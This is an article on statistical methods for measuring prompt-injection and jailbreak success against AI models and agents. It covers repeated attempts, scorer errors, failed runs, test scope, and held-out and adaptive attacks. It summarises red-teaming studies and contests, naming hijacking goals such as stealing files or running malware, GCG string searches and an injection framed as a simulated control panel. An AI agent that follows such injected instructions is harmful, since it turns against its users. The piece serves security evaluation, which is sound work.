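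Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, and its intervals were narrower. For benchmark accuracy, the usual standard error produced intervals that were too wide, because it includes variation from sampling questions even though the benchmark's questions are fixed.

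The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. A set of AI models averaged about 83% on two of the reasoning tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. Performance varied more between questions on the tables task, and more between runs on the arguments task. In a security test, the first pattern would suggest a few specific weaknesses to fix, and the second a general unreliability. Keller and colleagues also found that the question writers' difficulty labels had little to do with how difficult the questions were for the models. This is a reason to be wary when the writers of a test suite label their own attacks "easy" or "advanced".

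The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In the simple version above, the scenarios must resemble a random sample from the wider set, their effects must roughly follow a bell curve, and repeated runs of one scenario must be independent once its success rate is fixed. The analyst can check some of these assumptions against the data. NIST's three benchmarks consist of questions with right answers. Attack results often look very different, with attacks never succeeding in most scenarios and succeeding regularly in a few, and a bell curve may fit such results poorly. For a system on which no attack succeeded, the best-fitting value of v_j is minus infinity, so the model cannot produce an estimate without outside information.

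### An attacker who tries again

Repeated runs are a nuisance when the aim is to estimate a single-attempt rate, but they resemble what an attacker can do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) uses the same calculation for 90 attempts, which gives about 60%, to show how a published success rate can rise sharply without any improvement in the jailbreak (an attack that gets a model to produce content it is meant to refuse). The paper cautions that the formula may not describe attackers who adapt or requests of unequal difficulty.

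Unequal difficulty among scenarios can greatly change how many of them an attacker breaks with repeated attempts. Suppose that on one system every scenario has a 1% chance of failing at each attempt, while on another 99% of scenarios never fail and 1% always do. Both systems have a single-attempt attack success rate of 1%, so a test that runs each scenario once cannot distinguish them. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken about 63% of the scenarios on the first system and 1% on the second. The first system is again the case r = 0, and the second is r = 1.

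Which system is safer depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get into one company's email assistant would prefer the first system, where repeated attempts usually succeed. An attacker who sends one malicious email to each of a thousand assistants, and doesn't care which ones it works on, can expect about ten successes on average in either case.

If attempts are independent, applying the formula to the average rate gives the highest possible result, because any differences between scenarios lower it. Published figures are mostly well below this maximum. Schneier gives rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% within fifteen, while equal chances across scenarios would give 38% within fifteen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100. Equal chances would give 38% at ten,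 which is close to the reported rate, but 99% at 100.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences directly. They assume that success rates vary between requests according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds is then approximately

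1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests are very resistant, so the share that hold out shrinks slowly. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues also found that rankings can reverse. Against the model GPT-4.1-mini, one jailbreak method was less successful than another at a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

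Predicting from very few data points is riskier. A beta distribution matched to the first two figures for Opus 4.5 (4.7% and 33.6%) predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, but the reported figure is 63%. Some scenarios were evidently much more resistant than the early results implied.

A tester who has already made many attempts can calculate the rate for a smaller number without a model. If c of the m attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one success is

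1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

Averaging this over the scenarios gives the success rate within k attempts. The method needs a full set of attempts on every scenario, but many testers stop as soon as an attack works. Stopping early also distorts the single-attempt rate. Suppose an attack always fails on one scenario and always succeeds on another, with a limit of ten attempts per scenario. A tester who stops at the first success records one success in 11 attempts, or 9%, although the average single-attempt rate is 50%.

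Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) instead count a jailbreak as successful only if all k evaluations agree. Raising k from one to ten lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop came from an AI scorer that changed its verdicts, and it disappeared when they removed the scorer's randomness. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to check whether a result is reproducible, but it is a poor measure of danger when an attacker needs to succeed only once.

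### NIST's agent-hijacking experiments

NIST's *Technical Blog* of January 2025 reports an early test of repeated attempts on an AI agent. Staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo environments. They used five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to an outsider to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each goal and 80% with 25. If every attempt had the same 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the agents resisted some attacks consistently. Success rates differed greatly between goals and were high for one of the most damaging, getting the agent to download and run a malicious program.

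Better attacks made a bigger difference than repetition. The NIST staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute designed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the user tasks in the simulated office workspace, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. A confidence interval around the 11% could not have accounted for this increase, because both the interval and the formula for k attempts assume that the method of attack stays the same.

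NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers the later contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Participants found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models. Finding one success is a weak test of any one model, because with more than 250,000 attempts, even a success rate of one in a thousand would almost certainly have produced one. The success rates themselves differed sharply between models and are more useful for choosing between them.

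### Rates by number of attempts in a system card

AI developers publish test results for a new model in a system card. VentureBeat compared the system cards that four developers had published by spring 2026 and reported that only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success rates rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

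Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within one, ten and fifteen attempts on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks in public contests. The rates are 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Claude Opus 5. A month earlier, Schneier had reported 2.0% within fifteen attempts for Opus 5. Between the two reports, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and began testing with some of its safety filters switched on, so rates within fifteen attempts are comparable only within one edition of the benchmark.

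For other tests, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The attacker, an AI system that Gray Swan had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, made 200 attempts at each scenario. The last column below shows the share of scenarios that would have had at least one success if all scenarios had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent.

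| Model and setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Expected with equal vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) | over 99% |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 (68%) | over 99% |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 7 of 40 (18%) | 45% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 (7%) | 30% |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14%) | 13% |

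The models reasoned before answering in all these tests, and Anthropic had switched off its prompt injection detectors. The coding figure for Fable 5.1 mostly describes the older Claude Opus 4.8, because a safety filter diverted 95% of the requests to that model.

In tests of computer use, where the agent operates a graphical screen, attacks succeeded in five of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 and two of 2,800 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributes this difference to noise. All five successes against Opus 5 came from one scenario, and Fable 5.1 had the higher rate by scenarios. Treating the attempts against Opus 5 as independent gives an interval of 0.08% to 0.42% for the attack success rate, but the clustered standard error is more than twice the ordinary one, so this interval is too narrow. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of the 14 scenarios, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of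 0.2% to 34% for the share of similar scenarios in which 200 attempts would succeed at least once.

Precise percentages can also come from a small number of scenarios. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical environment succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 attempts with safeguards. The 78.6% and 57.1% figures match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If there were 14 scenarios, as in the September card, the confidence interval around 78.6% runs from 49% to 95%.

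In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards turned on. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.27% if the 1,100 attempts were independent, and 2.7% if the calculation relies only on the 110 scenarios. Counting scenarios with at least one successful attack can hide differences between models when nearly all of them meet that threshold. A stronger version of the coding attacker succeeded at least once in 40 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 of 40 against Sonnet 5, but its success rates per attempt were 91% and 19%.

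### What a success costs the attacker

Any limit on the number of attempts is somewhat arbitrary, and the attacker's budget may be a better guide. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, from a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, proposes a measure called expected cost per success:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs ÷ number of successful runs

If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $100 on average. In one of Irregular's hacking challenges, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In a harder challenge, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. The second challenge cost more than four times as much to solve, even though its success rate was higher.

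Irregular designed the measure for AI systems that attack, but the same division works for attacks on AI systems. The cost then includes writing the injections, running any AI model that helps to write them, and delivering them to the target. The pooled figure suits an attacker who has many targets and loses little by failing, but it can mislead when vulnerability is concentrated in a few scenarios. If attacks always succeed in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, the pooled cost at $1 an attempt is $100 per success, but an attacker facing one of the resistant scenarios could spend any amount without succeeding.

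Irregular acknowledges that cost matters less when a failed attempt could alert the defender or close off the route. Anthropic says of its own tests that real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they face, and that each further attempt makes detection more likely. Costs also differ between attackers and change as AI models become cheaper to run, so Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or reporting the amount of text processed alongside the price.

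With no successes, the formula divides by zero. Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Testers can then use the upper bound on the success rate to convert that amount into a lower bound on the cost per success. If the attempts were independent and equally expensive, the 95% lower bound is about a third of the total spent, so $10,000 without a success supports a claim of at least $3,300 per success. The claim is weaker if the testers spent the money on repeated runs of a few scenarios.

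## Mistakes in scoring whether an attack succeeded

The calculations so far take the scorer's labels as correct, but scorers miss some successful attacks and count some failed ones as successes.

### How scorers err

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. To score whether attacks succeeded, 39 papers used classifiers (models trained to label text), 35 used AI judges, 14 used keyword rules and 13 used human raters, often in combination.

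Some keyword rules count an attack as successful unless the reply contains a refusal phrase, so they wrongly count replies that neither refuse nor comply. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model that was asked for fake news and wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla. Other rules look for the text the attacker wanted, so they can count refusals that quote it as successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase.

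A program that checks what an agent did is usually more dependable, because it tests a fact, such as whether an email went to the attacker's address. Its errors come from badly chosen conditions for success. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that recorded a success whenever the agent used the tool the attacker was aiming for, even if the user's own task required that tool. Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs with a program that also checked how the agent had used the tool, and the attack success rate fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (three runs). A condition can also be too narrow. A program that inspects only the outbox will miss data leaked through a web request.

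AI judges can recognise a joke or a quoted refusal, but their verdicts depend on the prompt, the judging model and the cut-off for success. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 1,040 replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when grades of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges that do well on ordinary text may not do as well in security tests, where attacks can distort the replies and each model has its own style.

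People usually provide the reference labels, and they make mistakes too. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), the field has no agreed standards for choosing annotators.

### Measuring a scorer's errors

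A scorer's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks it labels as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks it labels as failures. Measuring either requires reference labels, normally careful human ones, and a definition of success that fits the threat.

Wan's team tried eight scorers on the same 1,040 replies to an automated jailbreak. The paper's first author had labelled 48 of the replies (4.6%) as successes. The table shows four of the scorers, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

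| Scorer | Successes found (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 45 | 20 | 94% | 98.0% | 6.3% |
| Keyword rule for refusals | 41 | 27 | 85% | 97.3% | 6.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 56% | 99.4% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 13 | 45 | 27% | 95.5% | 5.6% |

Of these four, OpenAI Moderation came closest to the human rate, although it missed 35 of the 48 successes. It also counted 45 failed attacks as successes, so its total was 10 too high.

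Raw agreement with human labels is a poor guide when successes are rare. A scorer that labelled every attack a failure would agree with the human on 95% of these replies. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human 92% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.21. *AdversaBench* (2026) likewise found that judges can have high agreement but a kappa near zero when most cases receive the same label.

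Small validation samples can also hide important errors. In *SynChain* (2026), people labelled 100 runs of an agent under attack without seeing an AI judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge on 96, and in the other four, the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. *SynChain* treats the p-value of 0.125 from McNemar's test as no evidence of a systematic difference, but the test cannot give a lower value with only four disagreements. The published kappa of 0.911 implies that 36 or 68 of the 100 attacks had failed, so the judge's specificity was 89% or 94%. At those values, a system that resisted every attack would appear to have an attack success rate of 11% or 6%.

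### Correcting the rate

Let p be the true attack success rate. The scorer's reported successes consist of the real successes it finds and the failures it mislabels:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 1%, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. In 1,000 attempts, the scorer finds nine of the ten real successes and wrongly counts about 30 of the 990 failures as successes. The observed rate is 3.9%, almost four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the reported successes are false. *Agentic Security* estimates that the pattern-matching scorers in most test tools have a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 70% against modern models. With a true rate of 1%, such a scorer would report a success rate of about 31%.

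Missed successes lower the observed success rate. If 5% of attacks succeed and the scorer detects 60% of those, with no false alarms, the observed rate is 3%.

Solving the equation for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, the formula gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / 0.87, or the true rate of 1%. In the second, it gives 0.03 / 0.6, or 5%. The estimate can also be negative. For example, an observed rate of 2% in the first example would give −1.1%. Analysts report a negative estimate as zero, but a result well below zero suggests that the scorer's specificity on this test was higher than they assumed.

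A correction is also needed when the scorer reports no successes. With 300 independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on the rate at which it reports success is 0.99%. If the scorer finds only 60% of successes, the bound on the true rate is 0.99% / 0.6, or about 1.7%. This bound holds at any specificity, because false alarms can only raise the reported rate.

### Uncertainty about the scorer

Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labelled examples. Suppose the 60% sensitivity in the last example came from a check in which the scorer found 30 of 50 known successes. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the sensitivity starts at 45%. Using 45%, and allowing a 2.5% chance of error for the sensitivity and another 2.5% for the attack results, raises the bound from 1.7% to 2.7% while keeping the overall confidence at 95%.

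Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the general case. Apart from some small-sample adjustments, it uses this variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here o is the observed success rate in n attempts, and p is the corrected rate. Se is the scorer's sensitivity, estimated from m₁ known successes, and Sp is its specificity, estimated from m₀ known failures. When the scorer is little better than guessing, the divisor is close to zero and the interval becomes very wide.

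Suppose a scorer reports 39 successes in 1,000 attempts, and an earlier check on 100 known successes and 100 known failures gave a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The corrected success rate is 1.0%. The 95% interval would run from 0% to 2.6% if the tester knew both error rates exactly, but it runs to 4.5% once the uncertainty about the scorer is included. Labelling 2,000 failures instead of 100 would lower the upper end to 2.9%. Specificity matters most here because nearly all the attempts are failures. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling would give 13 or 14 known failures for every known success.

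Lee's team also worked out when an AI judge is worth using, given that people have to label examples to calibrate it. By their formula, with a true rate of 1% and the scorer above, estimating the rate directly from human labels on a random sample of attempts gives about a quarter of the variance of the corrected judge's estimate. If the judge's specificity were 99.9%, the corrected judge would instead have about a quarter of the variance of the human labels alone.

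In a security test with few reported successes, people can review all of them and remove the false alarms. Missed successes are harder to rule out. If a person also checks 200 of the 961 attempts that the scorer labelled as failures and finds no successes, the upper bound on the share that were mislabelled is still about 1.5%, or 14 of the 961.

### Rescoring a scanner's results

Erez and colleagues studied how much garak's results depend on its scorers, 82% of which are rule-based. They ran version 0.13.2 on Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini with 25 categories of attack, using up to 100 prompts per category and repeating each scan three times. The replies were scored by garak's own scorers and by Grok-4.1, an AI model given general instructions for judging success.

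garak's detectors and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed least on "Continuation", at 1.3%, and most on "Misleading", at 97%. Disagreement alone doesn't show which scorer is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the replies in the 22 categories without giving it the other verdicts. garak's detectors matched GPT-5.2's labels 72% of the time on average, and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. On "Misleading", garak's detector matched only 2% of the time, so reversing its labels would have made it match almost every time. garak's detectors matched more often than Grok-4.1 in four categories, which is a reason not to replace every rule with an AI judge. Agreement peaked at 89.9% after the team had replaced 17 detectors. A majority vote of three AI judges did no better than Grok-4.1 alone.

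The paper's first author labelled 200 of the replies to check the verifier. The author and the verifier agreed on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. The verifier made ten false alarms and four misses. This is reasonable support for using the verifier as a reference, but the labels come from one person, and the 200 replies cover so many categories that each has only a few.

Erez and colleagues also put an interval around each category's attack success rate, calculated as

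rate ± (1 − agreement between Grok-4.1 and the verifier)

The paper's headline figure is that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way, but its agreement figures imply about 40 points for the "Topic" category, where the two models agreed on only 59.5% of replies. These figures are the furthest the verifier's rate could be from Grok-4.1's on the same replies if every disagreement pushed the rate in the same direction, so they are not confidence intervals. In practice, false alarms and misses partly cancel. The figures also leave out chance variation in the choice of prompts, so they would not shrink in a larger test. Publishing sensitivity and specificity for each category would have been more useful, because the correction formula needs both and neither can be worked out from a single agreement figure.

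### When the errors differ between models

Using one set of error rates for several models reduces the labelling needed, but it assumes that the scorer errs equally often on each model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when this assumption fails, the correction can make a comparison less accurate. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but scores from the AI judge Mistral Large placed Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points.

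The data from Wan's team show the same problem in a security test. The HarmBench classifier found 17 of the 22 successes against Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 against Llama-3, mainly because it missed fake news and fake reviews. Its labels gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. Correcting both rates with the classifier's overall sensitivity and specificity would change them to 6.9% and 2.4%, widening the gap even though the human labels put Llama-3's rate higher.

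Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model, with intervals, before applying the same correction to different models. The most reliable method in Fiedler's tests was PPI++, which starts from the success rate in a human-labelled sample of one model's replies, then adjusts it according to how the scorer's rate on the whole test differs from its rate on that sample. On the biology questions, it put Gemma 3 ahead by 14.9 points, about three times the real gap. Lee and colleagues point out that methods of this type become biased if the share of successes in the labelled sample differs from that in the test. A tester who adds successful attacks to the sample to measure sensitivity better therefore can't use PPI++ without allowing for the change.

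### Attempts that tested nothing

Some attempts end before they test anything, because a server times out, a simulated tool crashes or the attack never reaches the agent. A scorer with only two labels may record these as resisted attacks. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, found that Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 attacks, reported an attack success rate of 0% when the model's server had rejected every request. Applying the rule of three to that result would give an upper bound of 0.75%, although the agent had processed none of the attacks. A developer could also exploit this scoring by building a defence that makes the server reject requests.

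In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent because the program recognised only four descriptions of where to place them, but the runs still counted as attack attempts. One model's published attack success rate of 62.8% was inflated by a rule that counted any use of the target tool as a success. After delivery and scoring were both fixed, the model read the injected text in 41 of the 43 scenarios and never followed it.

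Bounite and Iklassov add a third label, "inconclusive", for server errors, rejected requests, crashes and runs cut off before the agent acted, and they report the share of inconclusive runs beside every success rate. A request blocked by the product's own safety filter still gives a valid result, because the filter is part of the system under test. A run that times out may still contain a successful attack, since the agent may have sent the stolen file before the time ran out. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses a test of agents' abilities rather than their security, grades timed-out runs on the state the agent left, and 11.8% of them pass. It excludes other infrastructure failures, which made up about 27% of the original trials.

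*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents, sets out a fuller reporting rule. Every rate comes with the number of successes, valid attempts, invalid attempts and technical failures. Technical failures include timeouts that persist after a fixed number of retries, tool environments that cannot recover from a crash, and unreadable output from the benchmark's own scorer. Li and colleagues report the rate of technical failures separately. If it exceeds 5% for any result, they move that result out of the main table and list the causes in an appendix. A measure with no eligible attempts appears as "N/A", not 0%. A run in which the defence should have been called but wasn't is invalid, so it cannot count in the defence's favour.

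The 5% limit on technical failures is generous for a system reported to have a very low attack success rate. Suppose 15 of 300 attempts fail for technical reasons and none of the other 285 succeeds. If the technical failures had nothing to do with the attacks, the upper confidence bound on the success rate is still about 1%. But an attack can itself cause a crash, for example by overloading a tool with text. If all 15 attacks would otherwise have succeeded, the success rate in the test was 5%. Publishing the counts lets readers work out both figures.

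An agent that does nothing presents a similar problem. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate phone apps, excludes runs in which the agent wasn't capable enough to reach the injected content, so its attack success rate covers only agents that encountered the attack. Bounite and Iklassov count runs without any tool call as failed attacks, but also report how often the agent acted and the attack success rate when it did. In cases where they could credit a defence with lowering the attack success rate, 35% to 69% of the attacks it stopped ended without a tool call.

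Even when a run finishes normally, its result can depend on the order in which the test program lists the agent's tools. Agent Security Bench sets this order using a random seed. Changing only the seed changed up to 17% of the verdicts for one agent, although its overall attack success rate moved by no more than five percentage points. Sorting the tools alphabetically puts the attacker's tool first because its name begins with a capital letter. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded with the tools in that order and 118 with the order reversed.

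## Which attacks and systems a result speaks for

Even if a confidence interval is calculated correctly and the scoring is perfect, the interval describes only the kinds of attack that the testers sampled. In statistics, the population is the group that a claim is about, and the sampling frame is the list that the sample is drawn from. A survey that takes telephone numbers from a directory can measure the opinions of the people listed there very precisely, but calling more of them reveals nothing about people without a listed number. In a security test, the frame is usually the set of attacks that the testers knew about or could generate. The interval accounts for chance in drawing from that set, but not for attacks outside it.

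Suppose a share w of the attacks that a product will face resembles the suite and succeeds at a rate p, while the rest succeeds at a rate q. The overall attack success rate is

w × p + (1 − w) × q

If all 300 independent attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper bound on p is 1%. If 10% of real attacks are of a kind missing from the suite, and half of those succeed, the overall success rate is at least 5%. Running 3,000 attempts instead of 300 could lower the bound on p to 0.1%, but the overall success rate would still be at least 5%.

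Random sampling from real attacks would solve much of this problem, and it would also allow an estimate of what the sample had missed. The Good–Turing method estimates the share of further attacks that will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once by the sample size, so six such kinds in 200 attacks would suggest a share of about 3%. But nobody has a complete list of real attacks to draw from, since companies record only the ones they notice. The mixture also changes, because when a product blocks one kind of attack, attackers send more of another. Statistical models don't remove the difficulty. The generalized accuracy that NIST estimates, for example, refers only to questions similar to those in the benchmark.

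### The parts of scope

The entry point of an attack can matter as much as the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, but attackers with 200 attempts against the same model in a graphical environment succeeded 78.6% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a three-week contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time on agents that call software tools, 3.13% on agents that operate a screen and 2.51% on coding agents. Some models departed from this order. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a screen, nearly twice its rate for tool use. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5 were much lower but in a similar ratio, at 1.1% for operating a screen and 0.6% for tool use. A company choosing a model to operate a browser would therefore learn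 little from either model's overall rate.

The attacker's knowledge also limits what a result covers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. White-box attackers have the model's internal parameters and can calculate how a change in the text would affect the output. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read outputs. Some also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, while others see only the finished reply. White-box access is realistic for a model whose parameters anyone can download, but attackers of a commercial service usually see only its replies.

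Attacks vary enormously in how many queries they use. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated method that searches for a string of text to add to a request, typically runs for 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to refine a string of about 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A test that allows 100 queries doesn't show whether a system would withstand such an attack. Nasr and colleagues deliberately give their attackers large resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break, although a buyer may reasonably care about both.

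The name of a model family is not enough to identify the system tested, because versions within a family can differ in robustness. The 20.0% attack success rate within fifteen attempts that Schneier quotes for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to the most capable version, and the other versions of GPT-5.6 were less robust. Successive generations can differ even more. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the same collection of attacks against two Google models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

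Tools and surrounding safeguards belong in the description too. The contest organisers asked vendors to switch off any default filters around their models, so the rates describe the models without protection that many customers would have. *CodeIPI*, a fixed suite for coding agents, tests them with a defensive prompt switched on. Its documentation gives the suite's version, the date of the last update (April 9, 2026), the number of samples (35 with an injection and 10 without) and the agent's tools (a command line and Python, with no network connection). An agent that resisted all 35 injections would have an upper bound of 8.2%, which would apply only to that set-up. Internet access, for example, would give an attacker more ways to steal data.

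The date of a test matters even when nothing in its description seems to have changed, because developers can update a model or filter without renaming the product, and attackers learn new methods.

### Held-out tests

A developer who knows the tests can improve the score without making the system much safer. The obvious way is to train the model on them, but choosing the version that scores best has a similar effect. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter against the same 100 attacks, every version really lets through 5% of such attacks, and their results vary independently by chance. About 92% of the time, the best version will let through two attacks or fewer. The developer can then report that the filter blocked at least 98% of the attacks, although it would let through about five of 100 new ones.

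Held-out tests guard against both problems, because the developer cannot train or tune against attacks it has not seen. According to a passage that the programmer Willison quotes, the company Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios withheld from Anthropic in an evaluation that Anthropic had commissioned. Outside security, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* runs volunteers' models on unseen data in a closed environment for the same reason. The programme began in July 2026 with image-analysis tasks.

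Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, discuss detecting leaked tests with a canary, a unique string that test writers put in the test data. If a model later reproduces the string, it has probably trained on the tests. A model that doesn't reproduce it may still have trained on a copy without the string. Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that models can learn a benchmark's general format and score better without seeing its questions. They write mainly about agents that do security work, but the concern applies equally to injection tests. If every attack in a suite arrives in a fake marketing email, a model could learn to distrust marketing emails, and new attacks in the same format would not reveal that this was all it had learned.

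A test can also stop being held out once its attacks are shared with developers. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the contest's attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, to help it improve its defences. If a laboratory trains its next model on those attacks, a good result on a benchmark built from them is weaker evidence that the model resists new attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

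Even results on attacks that a developer has never seen may poorly predict how a defence will perform against an attacker who can adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines static attacks as fixed templates that take no account of the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker observes how the deployed defence responds and revises the injection accordingly. Defences with very low published attack success rates have often failed later against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defences, most with attack success rates above 90%.

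In the Arena data, a model's result depends heavily on where the attacks came from. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario, and tried them on every model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have had a perfect score on a suite of those attacks, even though participants broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models.

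Public collections can have this bias built in. The organisers released 95 of the attacks on Qwen, choosing ones that had not worked on any closed model in their tests, which limits the harm from publication. Anyone who runs these attacks on one of those closed models should expect a success rate near zero. If none succeeded, the usual formula would give an upper bound of 3.1%, but that bound would be meaningless for prompt injection in general because the organisers chose attacks that had already failed on these models.

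An average over many kinds of attack also understates the danger from an attacker who can choose among them. If nine kinds never succeed and a tenth succeeds 20% of the time, the average is 2%, but an attacker who finds this out will use the tenth. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks* therefore reports the highest success rate of any attack in its static set and in its adaptive set. The highest of several measured rates is partly luck, so a tester should run the winning attack again on new scenarios. NIST did something similar in its agent-hijacking study by holding back some of the user tasks.

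### A contest as a sample

Contests bring in attackers who adapt, and NIST considers contests particularly useful for testing models that already withstand the known fixed attacks. But the Arena's 464 participants were not a random sample of real attackers, and a single person could strongly affect the results. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had not entered, several models might have looked safer.

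Attackers in the Arena also had more information than they would usually have. They saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, including the details of the tool call. A real attacker would have to guess or discover details such as the identifier of the email to hide. But each attack was limited to a single turn, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several exchanges.

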